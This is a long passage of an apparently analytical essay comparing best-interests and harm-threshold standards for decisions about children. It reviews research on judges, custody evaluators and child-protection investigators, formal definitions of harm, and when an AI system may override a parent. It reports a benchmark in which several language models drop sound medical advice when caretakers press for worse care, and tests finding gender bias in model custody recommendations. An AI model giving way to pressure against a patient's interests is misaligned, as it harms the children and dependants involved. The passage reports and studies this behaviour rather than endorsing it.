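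The recommendations can still help when a child's best interests are in doubt. *New Ethical Guidance on Pediatric Decision Making* describes a five-year-old girl in St Louis who was paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after a vehicle hit her. Her parents wanted a tracheostomy and a feeding tube so that she could go on living, but the clinicians weren't sure this was best for her. The hospital's ethicists reminded the clinicians that whether a life is worth living is a value judgement, and supported the parents' authority to decide. The girl had the operations without the clinicians having to agree that they were best for her.

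### When nobody already holds the decision

A harm threshold can settle a case without comparing the options because it leaves the choice with whoever already has it. Much of the rule's determinacy therefore comes from the presumption that parents should decide, which the English reformers also needed. A rule that parents always decide would be even more determinate, and no one would need to define harm to apply it, but it would not protect any children.

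Two separating parents both start with authority over their child, so leaving the decision with whoever already has authority doesn't resolve their dispute. If one offers Home A and the other Home B, and both homes pass the harm threshold whatever weights are used, the court still has to choose. It can use the threshold to rule out a dangerous parent, as Mnookin proposed in 1975, but it needs something else to choose between two fit parents, such as best interests, a presumption or a coin toss.

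The same difficulty can arise over medical treatment when parents live together. In a 2021 English case that Neefjes discusses, an experimental treatment had an estimated 10 per cent chance of curing a child's leukaemia. The mother wanted to try it, but the father thought the burdens were too great. Suppose a court found that neither choice would cause significant harm. The mother would then get her way if the law let either parent consent alone, and the father would get his if it required both to agree. The harm threshold can't determine which rule is right. Neefjes warns that if a court refused to hear the hospital's application because the threshold wasn't met, the parents might have to sue each other.

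## What studies of judges, evaluators and caseworkers have measured

So far the comparison of the two standards has relied on invented cases and on court rulings, such as the four that Birchley compared. Researchers have also measured how judges, psychologists and child protection staff decide. Some have tested whether these professionals reach the same decision when given the same facts. Others have tested whether irrelevant facts, such as a parent's sex, change the decision, or whether the professionals' predictions about children come true.

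Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on another. Judges who always chose the mother would agree perfectly but be completely biased, and judges who decided by tossing a coin would show no bias but disagree half the time.

### One relocation case, 355 judges

For *Benevolent Sexism in Judges* (2021), Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 355 American and Canadian judges a one-page custody problem at conferences between 2010 and 2019. In the problem, a couple with a six-year-old girl and a four-year-old boy divorced two years ago. The parent with primary custody, a geologist who has been at home with the children since losing a job, now has a lucrative job offer about 200 miles away. The other parent is a specialised lawyer who has the children three weekends in four and would have to give up that career to follow them. The judges could allow the move if it was in the children's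 best interests. The geologist was the mother in half of the judges' copies and the father in the other half.

The judges let the mother move in 56 per cent of cases and the father in 42 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The two versions differed only in the parent's sex, so it must have influenced some of the judges.

The judges also disagreed a great deal when they read the same version. If a share *p* of judges would allow a move, the probability that two judges chosen at random disagree is:

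2*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.56, the chance of disagreement is 49 per cent, close to the maximum of 50. This overstates the disagreement a little, because the Canadian version included some extra facts. But even among family court judges in New York, 19 per cent of whom let the mother move, two judges would disagree 31 per cent of the time. Family specialists at a conference in Texas allowed the move 43 per cent of the time, whichever parent asked.

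Judges probably agree more often in ordinary custody cases than in relocation cases, which are hard. The result is what we would expect in a hard case if Mnookin's argument is right, since the judges had to weigh a better income against regular contact with the other parent, with no agreement on how much each should count. It doesn't prove that the standard is indeterminate, because some of the judges may have made a mistake.

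Court records are a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study of 108 relocation cases in British Columbia, where courts allowed 59 per cent of mothers and 38 per cent of fathers to move. But mothers made 93 per cent of the requests, so the figure for fathers is based on about eight men. In another study, based on published opinions, courts refused 48 per cent of women's requests and 51 per cent of men's. Judges publish only some of their opinions, and the mothers and fathers in those cases may have had different reasons for wanting to move.

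### Whether family-law experience reduces bias

The psychologist Andrea Miller ran a similar experiment at the request of a group representing trial judges. According to the University of Illinois' *Study: Judges as susceptible to gender bias as laypeople*, 372 judges with recent custody experience divided a child's time between two parents. On average, they gave the mother about half a day a week more than the father, or roughly 26 days a year. Laypeople given the case favoured the mother by 0.15 of a day a week. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that 3 per cent of the judges gave the father more time than the mother.

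Judges with stronger support for traditional gender roles gave the mother more time. This suggests that they used their own views to set some of the weights the standard doesn't specify. This is a correlation, though, and the judges answered the gender-role questions after deciding the case, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their ruling.

Miller found that judges with more expertise in family law tended to be more biased. Rachlinski and Wistrich found nearly the opposite. Among judges who heard all sorts of cases, 70 per cent let the mother move and 48 per cent let the father move, compared with 30 and 26 per cent among family and juvenile court specialists.

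The specialists' small gap is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks, because there were only 107 of them. A rough calculation puts the true gap anywhere between 14 points in fathers' favour and 20 points in mothers' favour. A judge could also be biased when dividing a child's week but not when approving a move. It is still unclear whether experience reduces bias.

Other researchers have studied what judges say about mothers and fathers. *Judging the Best Interests of the Child* examines why judges under an explicitly gender-neutral statute gave differing accounts of the tender-years doctrine, and compares nine judges' accounts with their contested rulings. In Australia, researchers used AI to analyse more than 2,500 parenting judgments and concluded that the judges' language reflects long-standing gender biases, according to UNSW's *AI reveals gender bias in family courts*. A judge's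 wording can reveal an assumption, but it doesn't show that reversing the parents' sexes would have changed the order.

### Whether custody evaluators can predict

Courts often ask a psychologist to evaluate a family before a custody ruling. The psychologist interviews the parents and children, watches them together and gives them tests. *A Critical Assessment of Child Custody Evaluations* (Emery, Otto and O'Donohue, 2005) reviewed the science behind these evaluations and concluded that tests designed specifically for custody cases were "completely inadequate on scientific grounds". It also questioned the use of well-established tests of intelligence and personality. Such a test may measure a father's personality accurately without showing whether his daughter would do better living with him.

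In Scientific American, the same three psychologists wrote that no peer-reviewed journal had published a study of whether the custody tests were effective. They also found little evidence on basic questions, including whether overnight visits help or harm infants and whether evaluators should ask children which parent they prefer.

Psychologists can also draw poor conclusions from sound information. *Recognizing and avoiding bias to improve child custody evaluations* describes a review of 50 evaluations, which found evaluators selecting data that suited their conclusions, settling contested facts arbitrarily and presenting speculation as expert opinion. Research has been slow to improve, and Emery and colleagues (2016) still described studies that directly address critical family court questions as limited or absent. They thought this allowed advocates to make misleading claims about what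 research shows.

To learn whether a test works, researchers would need to follow children for years and compare those whose placement matched the test's recommendation with similar children whose placement didn't. Without such studies, nobody knows how often evaluators are right. This lack of evidence supports Mnookin's view that judges lack reliable predictions, but some predictions may still be useful. A psychologist who warns that a violent father will probably hit his children again has better evidence than one who predicts which of two fit parents will raise the happier teenager.

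Emery, Otto and O'Donohue wanted more parents to reach their own agreements and wanted legislatures to adopt more definite rules, preferably the approximation rule. They would still let evaluators testify, but only to opinions with an adequate scientific basis.

### Predictable awards under an indeterminate standard

A defender of best interests might reply that custody awards are often easy to predict. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite one set of estimates in which mothers get primary custody in 68 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the place. A statistical model that always predicted primary custody for the mother would therefore be right most of the time. A model that also included who was looking after the child and which parent the child preferred might be more accurate.

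If such a model predicted 90 per cent of awards from those few facts, it would show that judges share a habit, but not that the best-interests standard requires it. The test of whether the standard is determinate is whether a judge who broke the habit would have misapplied the law. If the model predicts that a fit father will lose and the judge awards him custody after weighing all the relevant factors, the judge has usually made no legal error.

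Judges' habits can also change while the standard stays the same. Czech law is gender-neutral and makes the child's best interests the guiding principle. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, report that Czech courts awarded sole custody to the mother in 86.6 per cent of cases in 2012 but only 64.5 per cent in 2024. A model that always predicted an award to the mother would therefore have become much less accurate. If the standard had made the earlier awards predictable, the decline in awards to mothers would be hard to explain without a large change in families' circumstances.

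### Child protection investigators

Harm thresholds have been tested more rigorously, because child protection agencies often assign cases to investigators by rotation, so similar families get different investigators more or less by chance. Some investigators remove children much more readily than others. This variation is evidence of inconsistency, and researchers can also use it to estimate how removal affects children.

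In an invented example, a strict investigator removes 25 of every 100 children and a lenient one removes 15. Years later, 22 of the strict investigator's 100 children have committed crimes, compared with 20 of the lenient one's. The two would make the same decision about 90 of every 100 children, so the difference in crime must come from the other ten. Removal therefore added two offenders among those ten, an increase of 20 percentage points in their chance of offending. The method assumes that the strict investigator would remove every child the lenient one would, and that investigators affect later crime only by removing children.

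The economist Joseph Doyle applied this method in Illinois in 2007 and found that children on the margin of removal, especially older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home. Those who went into foster care had higher rates of delinquency and teenage pregnancy, and earned less. Max Gross and Jason Baron later used the method in Michigan and found that foster care made children on the margin of removal safer and improved their schooling. Most of the children placed in care eventually went home, so their stay may have given their parents time to recover.

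The two studies suggest that investigators in one state removed too many borderline children, while investigators in another may have removed too few. They provide no evidence about children in extreme danger, whom every investigator would remove.

Baron, Doyle and three colleagues used a similar approach in 2024 to measure racial disparity in removals across more than 200,000 Michigan maltreatment reports. Removal rates alone would be an unfair comparison if children of one race faced more danger at home, so the researchers compared children with the same potential for further maltreatment if left with their parents. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed, so they estimated it from the cases of investigators who left nearly every child at home.

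One study found that a report about a Black child was 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than a report about a white child at the same risk of further maltreatment. The staff who screen hotline calls accounted for up to 19 per cent of the gap, and investigators for the rest. The gap was concentrated among children who were at risk, so part of the problem may be that investigators leave white children in dangerous homes. Removing fewer Black children would narrow the gap but wouldn't protect those white children.

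A threshold can therefore leave plenty of room for bias. Its wording may not be the only cause, because officials don't always follow it. The law professor Clare Huntington, in a contribution to the 2013 symposium summarised by Duke Law School, explains that most states had replaced a simple best-interests inquiry with a requirement of imminent harm before removal. Fewer children were in foster care afterwards, but agencies and courts did not always follow the stricter rules.

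### Differences between English councils

Every council in England applies the same test of significant harm, yet councils in the North East look after roughly twice as many children per head as those in London. Much of this variation reflects need. Paul Bywaters and his colleagues found that children in the poorest tenth of UK neighbourhoods were over ten times more likely to be in care or on a child protection plan than children in the richest tenth.

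But Bywaters's team also compared equally poor neighbourhoods in different English councils and found that the better-off councils tended to intervene more. They may do so because they have more money and staff for each poor family. A family's chance of losing a child therefore seems to depend partly on which council it lives under. These figures are less convincing than the Michigan study, because equally poor neighbourhoods can still differ in how many children are in danger. The care figures also include children whose parents agreed to the arrangement, so they don't measure only how courts apply section 31.

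### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have given the same cases to two groups of decision-makers, one applying best interests and the other a harm threshold. The experiments with judges used only best interests, and the studies of investigators examined only child protection. Neefjes compared countries with different standards, but their courts heard different cases. The 49 per cent disagreement over the geologist's move can't be compared with the differences between investigators, because it comes from a single hard case and the figures for investigators come from whole caseloads.

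A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could take 60 real disputes between parents and doctors or social workers and remove the outcomes. They would then randomly assign several hundred judges, doctors and social workers to apply either the best-interests standard or a harm threshold. Both groups would decide whether the court should override the parents.

For each dispute, the researchers would calculate how often two members of the same group disagree. To measure bias, they would also change the parents' race, sex or religion in half the copies. They would have to include ordinary disputes as well as famous court cases, because a harm threshold should be clearest in the ordinary ones.

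If two members of the best-interests group disagreed in 30 per cent of cases and two members of the harm group in 15 per cent, the harm threshold would have produced more consistent decisions on those cases. But members of the harm group might have agreed more often by leaving several children in danger. The researchers would also need to know what happened to the children, or at least how many obviously dangerous choices each group let stand.

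Assigning real families at random to one standard or the other would give better evidence about outcomes. In a comparable study, Emery randomly assigned divorcing parents to mediation or litigation and followed them for twelve years, according to Duke Law School. Random assignment would be much harder to justify if it affected whether a child was protected from serious harm.

### Language models and a Czech divorce

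Language models make one part of such experiments easier, since a researcher can give a model the same case many times and change one detail. Harašta and colleagues did this because people without lawyers increasingly ask chatbots what to expect from a court. They tested GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 on one realistic divorce and told each model to apply Czech law. None of these was its maker's most capable model, so stronger ones may behave differently.

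The scenario describes the couple's home, incomes, debts, children and schools. In one version the parents are Adam and Eve, and in the other they are Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers then gave one parent one of nine problems:

- clinical depression;
- regular intravenous drug use;
- heavy drinking;
- large hidden debts;
- computer gaming that disrupts sleep;
- repeatedly hurting the children;
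- repeatedly hurting the other parent;
- restricting the children's social contacts;
- moving the children three hours away without the other parent's consent.

Each model received every combination 20 times and proposed how to divide the children's time. Discarding answers without a usable ratio left 2,494 results.

Eve took parental leave and earns less than Adam, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. Parent2 also took leave and earns less, so the fair comparisons are between Eve and Parent2, and between Adam and Parent1. The table gives the average share of time that went to the parent with the problem. Its last column subtracts the gap between the unnamed parents from the gap between Eve and Adam, leaving the part that appears only when the parents have names.

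| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 | Gap added by names, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 31.8% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 48.9% | 34.5% | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 30.2% | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 38.5% | 40.7% | 41.6% | 0 |

Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more time than the unnamed parent in her position, but their figures show that Llama 3.3 gave her slightly less. Llama's preference for Eve over Adam seems to come entirely from her role in the family. In the other three models, the names themselves made a difference.

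The largest shifts came from Claude Haiku 4.5. When Eve repeatedly hurt her partner, its answers gave her an average of 68 per cent of the children's time, compared with 30 per cent for Parent2 and 27 per cent for Adam when they did the same. When she repeatedly hurt the children, she got 67 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Parent2 and 8 per cent for Adam. These figures are strange enough that some might come from a mix-up over which number belonged to which parent. The researchers generally didn't keep the models' full answers, so this is hard to check.

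The models weren't always consistent, either. When Parent1 had moved the children away, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that parent an average of 42 per cent of the time, but its answers to the identical prompt had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Llama 3.3 was consistent about a depressed parent, dividing the time equally in every valid answer. But the study can't show whether equal time was right, because it had no record of what a Czech court would have ordered or what would have been good for the children.

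Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary. They used a single family, always mentioned Adam or Parent1 first, and did not test for statistical significance. A much larger study of criminal sentencing suggests the problem isn't limited to their scenario. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed legally irrelevant details in Chinese criminal cases and found inconsistency and bias across 16 models. The models whose answers changed more often tended to be less biased, so making a model more consistent may not make it fairer. Newer and larger models did not do significantly better.

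Both studies asked models to apply existing law. Researchers could adapt the Czech design to compare the two standards. They would keep the family the same, tell the model to apply best interests in half the runs and a harm threshold in the other half, and ask each time whether to override a parent. The results would describe only the models, and a judge might respond quite differently to the change of standard.

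## Defining harm for a machine, 2022 to 2026

Mr Justice Hedley could refuse to define significant harm and still decide the case. But a harm threshold binds an AI system only if someone can work out from the facts whether a choice crosses it. Developers can describe harm to a language model in words. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), for example, reproduces a list of considerations for Claude, Anthropic's model, which includes how probable, severe and reversible a harm is and how vulnerable the people involved are. Like the list in Section 402, however, it has no weights. Since 2022 several groups of researchers have tried to define harm with a formula instead.

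### Better off without it

Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson turned this idea into what they call the first statistical definition of harm.

The account has difficulty with omissions. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but hardly anyone would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues therefore compare what a person did with a *default action*. If Alice owes Bob nothing, the default is to give him no clubs, so she does no harm. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and she harms him by keeping them.

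Let *U* be how well someone does after an act, and *U*₀ how well she would have done after the default action. The expected harm *h* and expected benefit *b* of the act are:

*h* = average of max(0, *U*₀ − *U*)

*b* = average of max(0, *U* − *U*₀)

The averages cover everything that might happen to her. Taking the larger of zero and the difference keeps gains in one possible outcome from cancelling losses in another. The average gain from the act is *b* − *h*, so a system that maximises average utility will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To prevent this, Richens and colleagues have the system maximise the average of *U* minus λ*h*, where λ (lambda) is its *harm aversion*. Harm gets no special weight when λ is 0, and a unit of harm counts twice as much as a unit of benefit when λ is 1.

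### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
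| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and no treatment is the default, both treatments have an average utility of 0.8. But Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, so it scores 0.7 when λ is 1, and the system chooses Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically make the same choice.

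If only Treatment 2 is available, it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. A system with λ above 3 would withhold the treatment, even though it saves four patients for every one it kills. Richens and colleagues think fairly large values of λ suit medicine, and tried 10 and 100 in a model of the drug aripiprazole. Setting λ at 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

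The table's figure of 10 harmed patients depends on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have survived untreated. A trial would show only that 50 in 100 patients survive without treatment and 80 survive with it. Treatment 2 could harm anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100, depending on how many of the 20 who die on it would have lived untreated. Treatment 1 would produce the same trial results, so researchers couldn't use the trial to tell the two apart. Knowing how each drug works might help, but a bigger trial wouldn't, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

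Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, therefore look for decision rules that limit the worst loss consistent with the data. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that trial data can determine the average value of such a measure only if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. A penalty for "died when treated but would have lived untreated" depends on two outcomes together, so it generally can't be split this way. They also show that when there are only two options, any measure that can be split ranks them as some ordinary utility would. In a dispute over whether to treat, a separate penalty for harm therefore either adds nothing that an ordinary utility couldn't express or relies on assumptions that can't be checked with trial data.

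### Falling below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and a different act would have led to a better one. They put a number on the harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). If *d* is the default level, *u* is how well the person actually does, and *u*′ is the best she could have done under another act, the harm is:

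max(0, min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*)

Suppose a waiter can expect a tip of 20 dollars, but the customer has only 5 dollars and leaves 1. She harms him by 4 dollars, not 19, because she could have left at most 5. If she had 30 dollars and left 20, she would do no harm, though he would have been happier with 30.

Beckers and colleagues set being cured as the default for both treatments. Treatment 1 harms 16 of the 20 patients in 100 who die on it, because those 16 would have survived on Treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all 20 who die on it, including those the disease would have killed, because the drug killed them first. Both definitions make Treatment 2 the more harmful, but only the one from Beckers and colleagues counts Treatment 1 as harmful at all.

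Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This objection is strong against using the harm score alone, as a harm threshold would, but weaker against the full proposal of Richens and colleagues, which also counts utility. Under that proposal, Treatment 1 still scores 0.8 and no treatment 0.5, whatever λ is.

Richens and colleagues reply with the case of an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, but a different sniper would have shot him if the officer had attempted the rescue. The officer seems to have done no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. The definition from Beckers and colleagues can still count the officer's decision as harmful, because it allows a comparison in which he attempts the rescue and the other sniper does not shoot. Their definition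 can also be slow to compute when there are many variables, though they expect most practical cases to be manageable.

### Three tuberculosis treatments

Both examples above have only two outcomes, survival and death. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows what can go wrong with more options and more outcomes. In its invented example, a patient with latent tuberculosis can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics.

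| Outcome, from worst to best | Score | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cured, with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cured, without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

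Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the new one would leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, who all do better than they would have untreated. Some of the others may also be better off, if they would otherwise have died. So the antibiotics help between half and two thirds of patients, and the doctor switches to them.

Weak antibiotics then do better than strong ones for between a half and two thirds of patients, so the doctor switches again. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off, mostly because resistant tuberculosis is worse than latent tuberculosis. The doctor has reduced harm at each step but ended up with a treatment that is more harmful than none.

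The cycle arises because the rule counts how many patients are worse off without measuring how much worse off they are, and because each comparison uses a new baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also defines harm by comparing pairs of actions, measures the size of the loss as well as the share of people who suffer it.

The formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss, and it avoids the cycle if the default stays fixed, because each option then gets a single score. Koch and Imai also report a proof, from a companion paper, that preferences based on counterfactual losses can be coherent. But the choice of default can then decide which option ranks first. All three options here have the same average score, 3.5, and the default cannot do harm compared with itself, so if each of the others does some harm, any λ above 0 puts the default first.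 A system whose default is no treatment would then leave the patient untreated, while one whose default is strong antibiotics would prescribe them.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its average utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. Rankings by average utility can't form a cycle, and researchers can estimate the averages from ordinary trials without knowing what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. But this measure doesn't distinguish a patient whom the drug killed from one whom the disease killed, and it rates Treatments 1 and 2 as equally good.

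Expected utility also needs a number for each outcome, and in the tuberculosis case those numbers determine how the treatments rank. Scoring the six outcomes 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 puts strong antibiotics first, with an average of 6, then weak ones at 5 and no treatment at about 4.2. Scoring them 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverses the order. Both sets of scores keep the outcomes in the same order, from death to complete cure. A designer who adopts expected utility to avoid the cycle therefore has to supply the kind of values that Mnookin said custody law lacked.

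### A parent who refuses treatment

The two girls with leukaemia from the discussion of Diekema's conditions illustrate how the default affects a harm threshold. As before, chemotherapy gives the newly diagnosed girl a 90 per cent chance of survival and the girl who has relapsed a 20 per cent chance. Survival scores 100 and the burdens of treatment subtract 15, so a girl who survives treatment scores 85 and one who dies despite it scores −15. A girl whose parents refuse treatment dies and scores 0.

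If treatment is the default, refusing it does 85 points of harm to a girl who would have survived. If the untreated illness is the default, refusal is the default action and can't do harm, but treatment does 15 points of harm to a girl who dies anyway.

| Expected harm | Treatment is the default | Untreated illness is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, new leukaemia | 76.5 | 0 |
| Refusing, relapse | 17 | 0 |
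| Treating, new leukaemia | 0 | 1.5 |
| Treating, relapse | 0 | 12 |

If illness is the default, parents who refuse treatment for the newly diagnosed girl only fail to give her a benefit worth 76.5 points. A system that could override them only for doing harm would have to let her die, however low its threshold. A harm threshold for refusals is therefore useless unless the default is treatment or some adequate level of care. The same problem arises if harm is measured against a default utility *d*, because refusal does harm if *d* is set to the life of a child who recovers, but not if it is set to what an untreated child can expect.

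For the girl who has relapsed, changing the default can reverse the decision even if the system also counts benefits. If λ is 1 and treatment is the default, treatment scores 5 and refusal scores −17, so the system favours treatment. If illness is the default instead, treatment scores 5 − 12 = −7 and refusal scores 0, so the system favours refusal. The medical facts, the values and the harm aversion are the same in both calculations.

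Even with treatment as the default, a designer must decide what to compare with the threshold. Refusal causes the girl who has relapsed an average of 17 points of harm, but it also spares her 12 points of suffering in the cases where treatment would have failed, for a net loss of 5. A threshold of 10 would allow an override if the system counts only the harm refusal causes, but not if it subtracts the suffering refusal prevents.

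### Who chooses the default

Richens and colleagues leave the default to whoever uses the formula, much as researchers choose what to compare a drug with in a trial. Their examples suggest the right default depends on duty. A doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient, while a passing stranger who does nothing only fails to help. A parent is surely more like the doctor, but that judgement depends on a view of what parents owe their children, which is the baseline question Saunders raised in bioethics.

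Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that people can disagree about the default. In their example, an AI system misses a tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. The definition shows where the two sides differ, which may help them argue more clearly, but it doesn't settle who is right.

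In practice, designers often choose inaction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes withholding an AI's prediction if releasing it would raise the odds of a designer-specified harmful event by more than a set amount. The paper assumes that withholding is the cautious option and notes that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. Deciding whether to treat a child's leukaemia is one such case.

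*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a contract fix the default for comparison before the system acts, so that an operator can't later choose whichever comparison makes the system look harmless. The default is the action that serves the same purpose with the least outside authority and commitment. That seems sensible for a system handling payments or databases, but it could favour not intervening when a child is sick.

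Stating the default openly also matters because outsiders can't reliably work it out. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observing an AI system's behaviour can narrow down what it treats as harmful, but can't in general identify it exactly. Two systems could make identical recommendations in every tested case and still make different ones for the next family.

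## When an AI system may override a caretaker

An AI system can use a formula to score harm, but someone still has to decide how high the score must be before the system may overrule a parent. Hardly anyone has written about this question. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) comes close by asking students whether a care robot should stop an elderly person from walking around the house at some risk of falling, and whether it must tell the family if the person plans suicide. The paper leaves these questions open and adds that a robot looking after a child would raise many more.

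Guidance on AI for children mostly states aims. *UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children* (2021) lists nine guidelines, such as supporting children's development and ensuring their safety, but none covers disagreements with parents. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) bases two duties on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child: to act in a child's best interests and to prevent harm. These duties can conflict when a parent's choice is harmless but not the best one for the child.

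### From advice to action

Suppose a four-year-old with asthma has been wheezing all afternoon, and his mother wants to wait until morning before calling a doctor. The family has an AI system that manages the calendar, orders medicines and makes phone calls, and a robot that it controls. The system could do any of these things:

- *Advise against her choice.* It recommends that a doctor see the boy tonight, and she decides.
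- *Refuse an instruction.* She asks it to cancel his appointment at the asthma clinic, and it declines.
- *Alert someone.* It informs the boy's father, his doctor or the emergency services.
- *Act against her.* The robot gives the boy his inhaler after she has told it not to.

An AI system never overrides a mother by advising her, because she still makes the decision. Refusing to help her usually doesn't override her either, since she can do the task herself, such as phoning a clinic. It would if the system controlled the only key to the medicine cupboard. The effect of alerting someone else depends on who receives the alert. Telling a father who has equal authority may start a private dispute between the parents, while child protection staff can ask a court to take the decision away from both of them.

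Advice therefore needs only a guidance principle, and best interests is a reasonable one. Refusals are harder to classify. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) proposes, mainly with doctors in mind, that people shouldn't hand a task to an autonomous robot unless they reasonably believe it will respect their own moral and legal duties. Applied to parents, the principle counts against building a robot that would lock a child out in the cold on a parent's orders, because parents have no right to do that themselves. It doesn't settle how a robot should respond to an order that parents are entitled to give but that is bad for the child.

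An AI system that defers to caretakers also has to identify them correctly. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) lists a type of misuse in which adults use AI to pose as parents, teachers or coaches and get information or compliance from minors. A system that deferred to anyone claiming to be a parent would give these adults a parent's authority.

### How well models advise caretakers

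The most detailed evidence is about advice. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces CareDistance, a benchmark built from clinical guidelines and professional reference works. Its 450 cases are divided equally among children, older adults and animals, and each has a recommended action and a worse alternative. The model under test plays the doctor or vet, and a second model plays the parent, adult child or pet owner for up to five exchanges.

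In the neutral version, the caretaker asks what to do and then follows up on the advice. In another, the facts about the patient are the same, but the caretaker keeps asking for the worse alternative. Another model judges when the advice first becomes inappropriate, defined as putting the patient at a meaningful clinical disadvantage. The table covers only cases where the model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate.

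| Model | Advice became inappropriate, neutral version | Advice became inappropriate, caretaker wanted worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most failures came after the first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 had given way in 7 per cent of cases by its first reply, 42 per cent after one follow-up and 70 per cent by the fifth exchange. When the caretaker didn't ask for the worse option, their manner, such as seeking validation or showing distress, raised failure rates by only 2 to 7 percentage points. But when the caretaker asked for that option and stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 34 to 65 per cent.

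Mishra and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who wanted the worse care. In 112 cases about older adults, either the patient or the patient's adult child made the request. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The right advice may well be the same for both, but a competent adult may refuse treatment for herself on grounds that wouldn't entitle her to refuse it for someone else, so a good adviser would at least want to know what the patient thinks. When an adult child wanted the worse option, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested checking them, in only 12.6 per cent of the replies that went wrong, compared with 17.5 per cent of the final replies that were still appropriate.

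The table may exaggerate the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about children and older adults. On matched conversations, they found that the request raised the failure rate by 20 and 17 points, compared with 47 points in the AI judge's ratings. The simulated caretakers also never stopped pressing, and the study doesn't show how often real caretakers stop.

CareDistance doesn't show how often the models accepted choices that would justify an override. When the caretaker wanted worse care, the judge rated the potential harm as moderate or severe in 78 to 91 per cent of failures, depending on the model. But it rated only how bad the harm would be, and a harm threshold also requires an assessment of how likely it is. The benchmark also counts a reply as agreeing with the caretaker if it merely permits the worse option. A doctor who considers a choice within the zone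 of parental discretion may permit it while still explaining that another is better. A benchmark could usefully score that reply separately.

In the cases about children, Mishra and colleagues instructed the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the parent's preferences. When parents asked for worse care and gave reasons or showed distress, the instruction cut the failure rate from 40 to 32 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57 to 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. A model that drops sound advice when a parent insists is a poor candidate for stronger powers, because the parent could probably persuade it not to use them either.

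### OpenAI's alerts to parents

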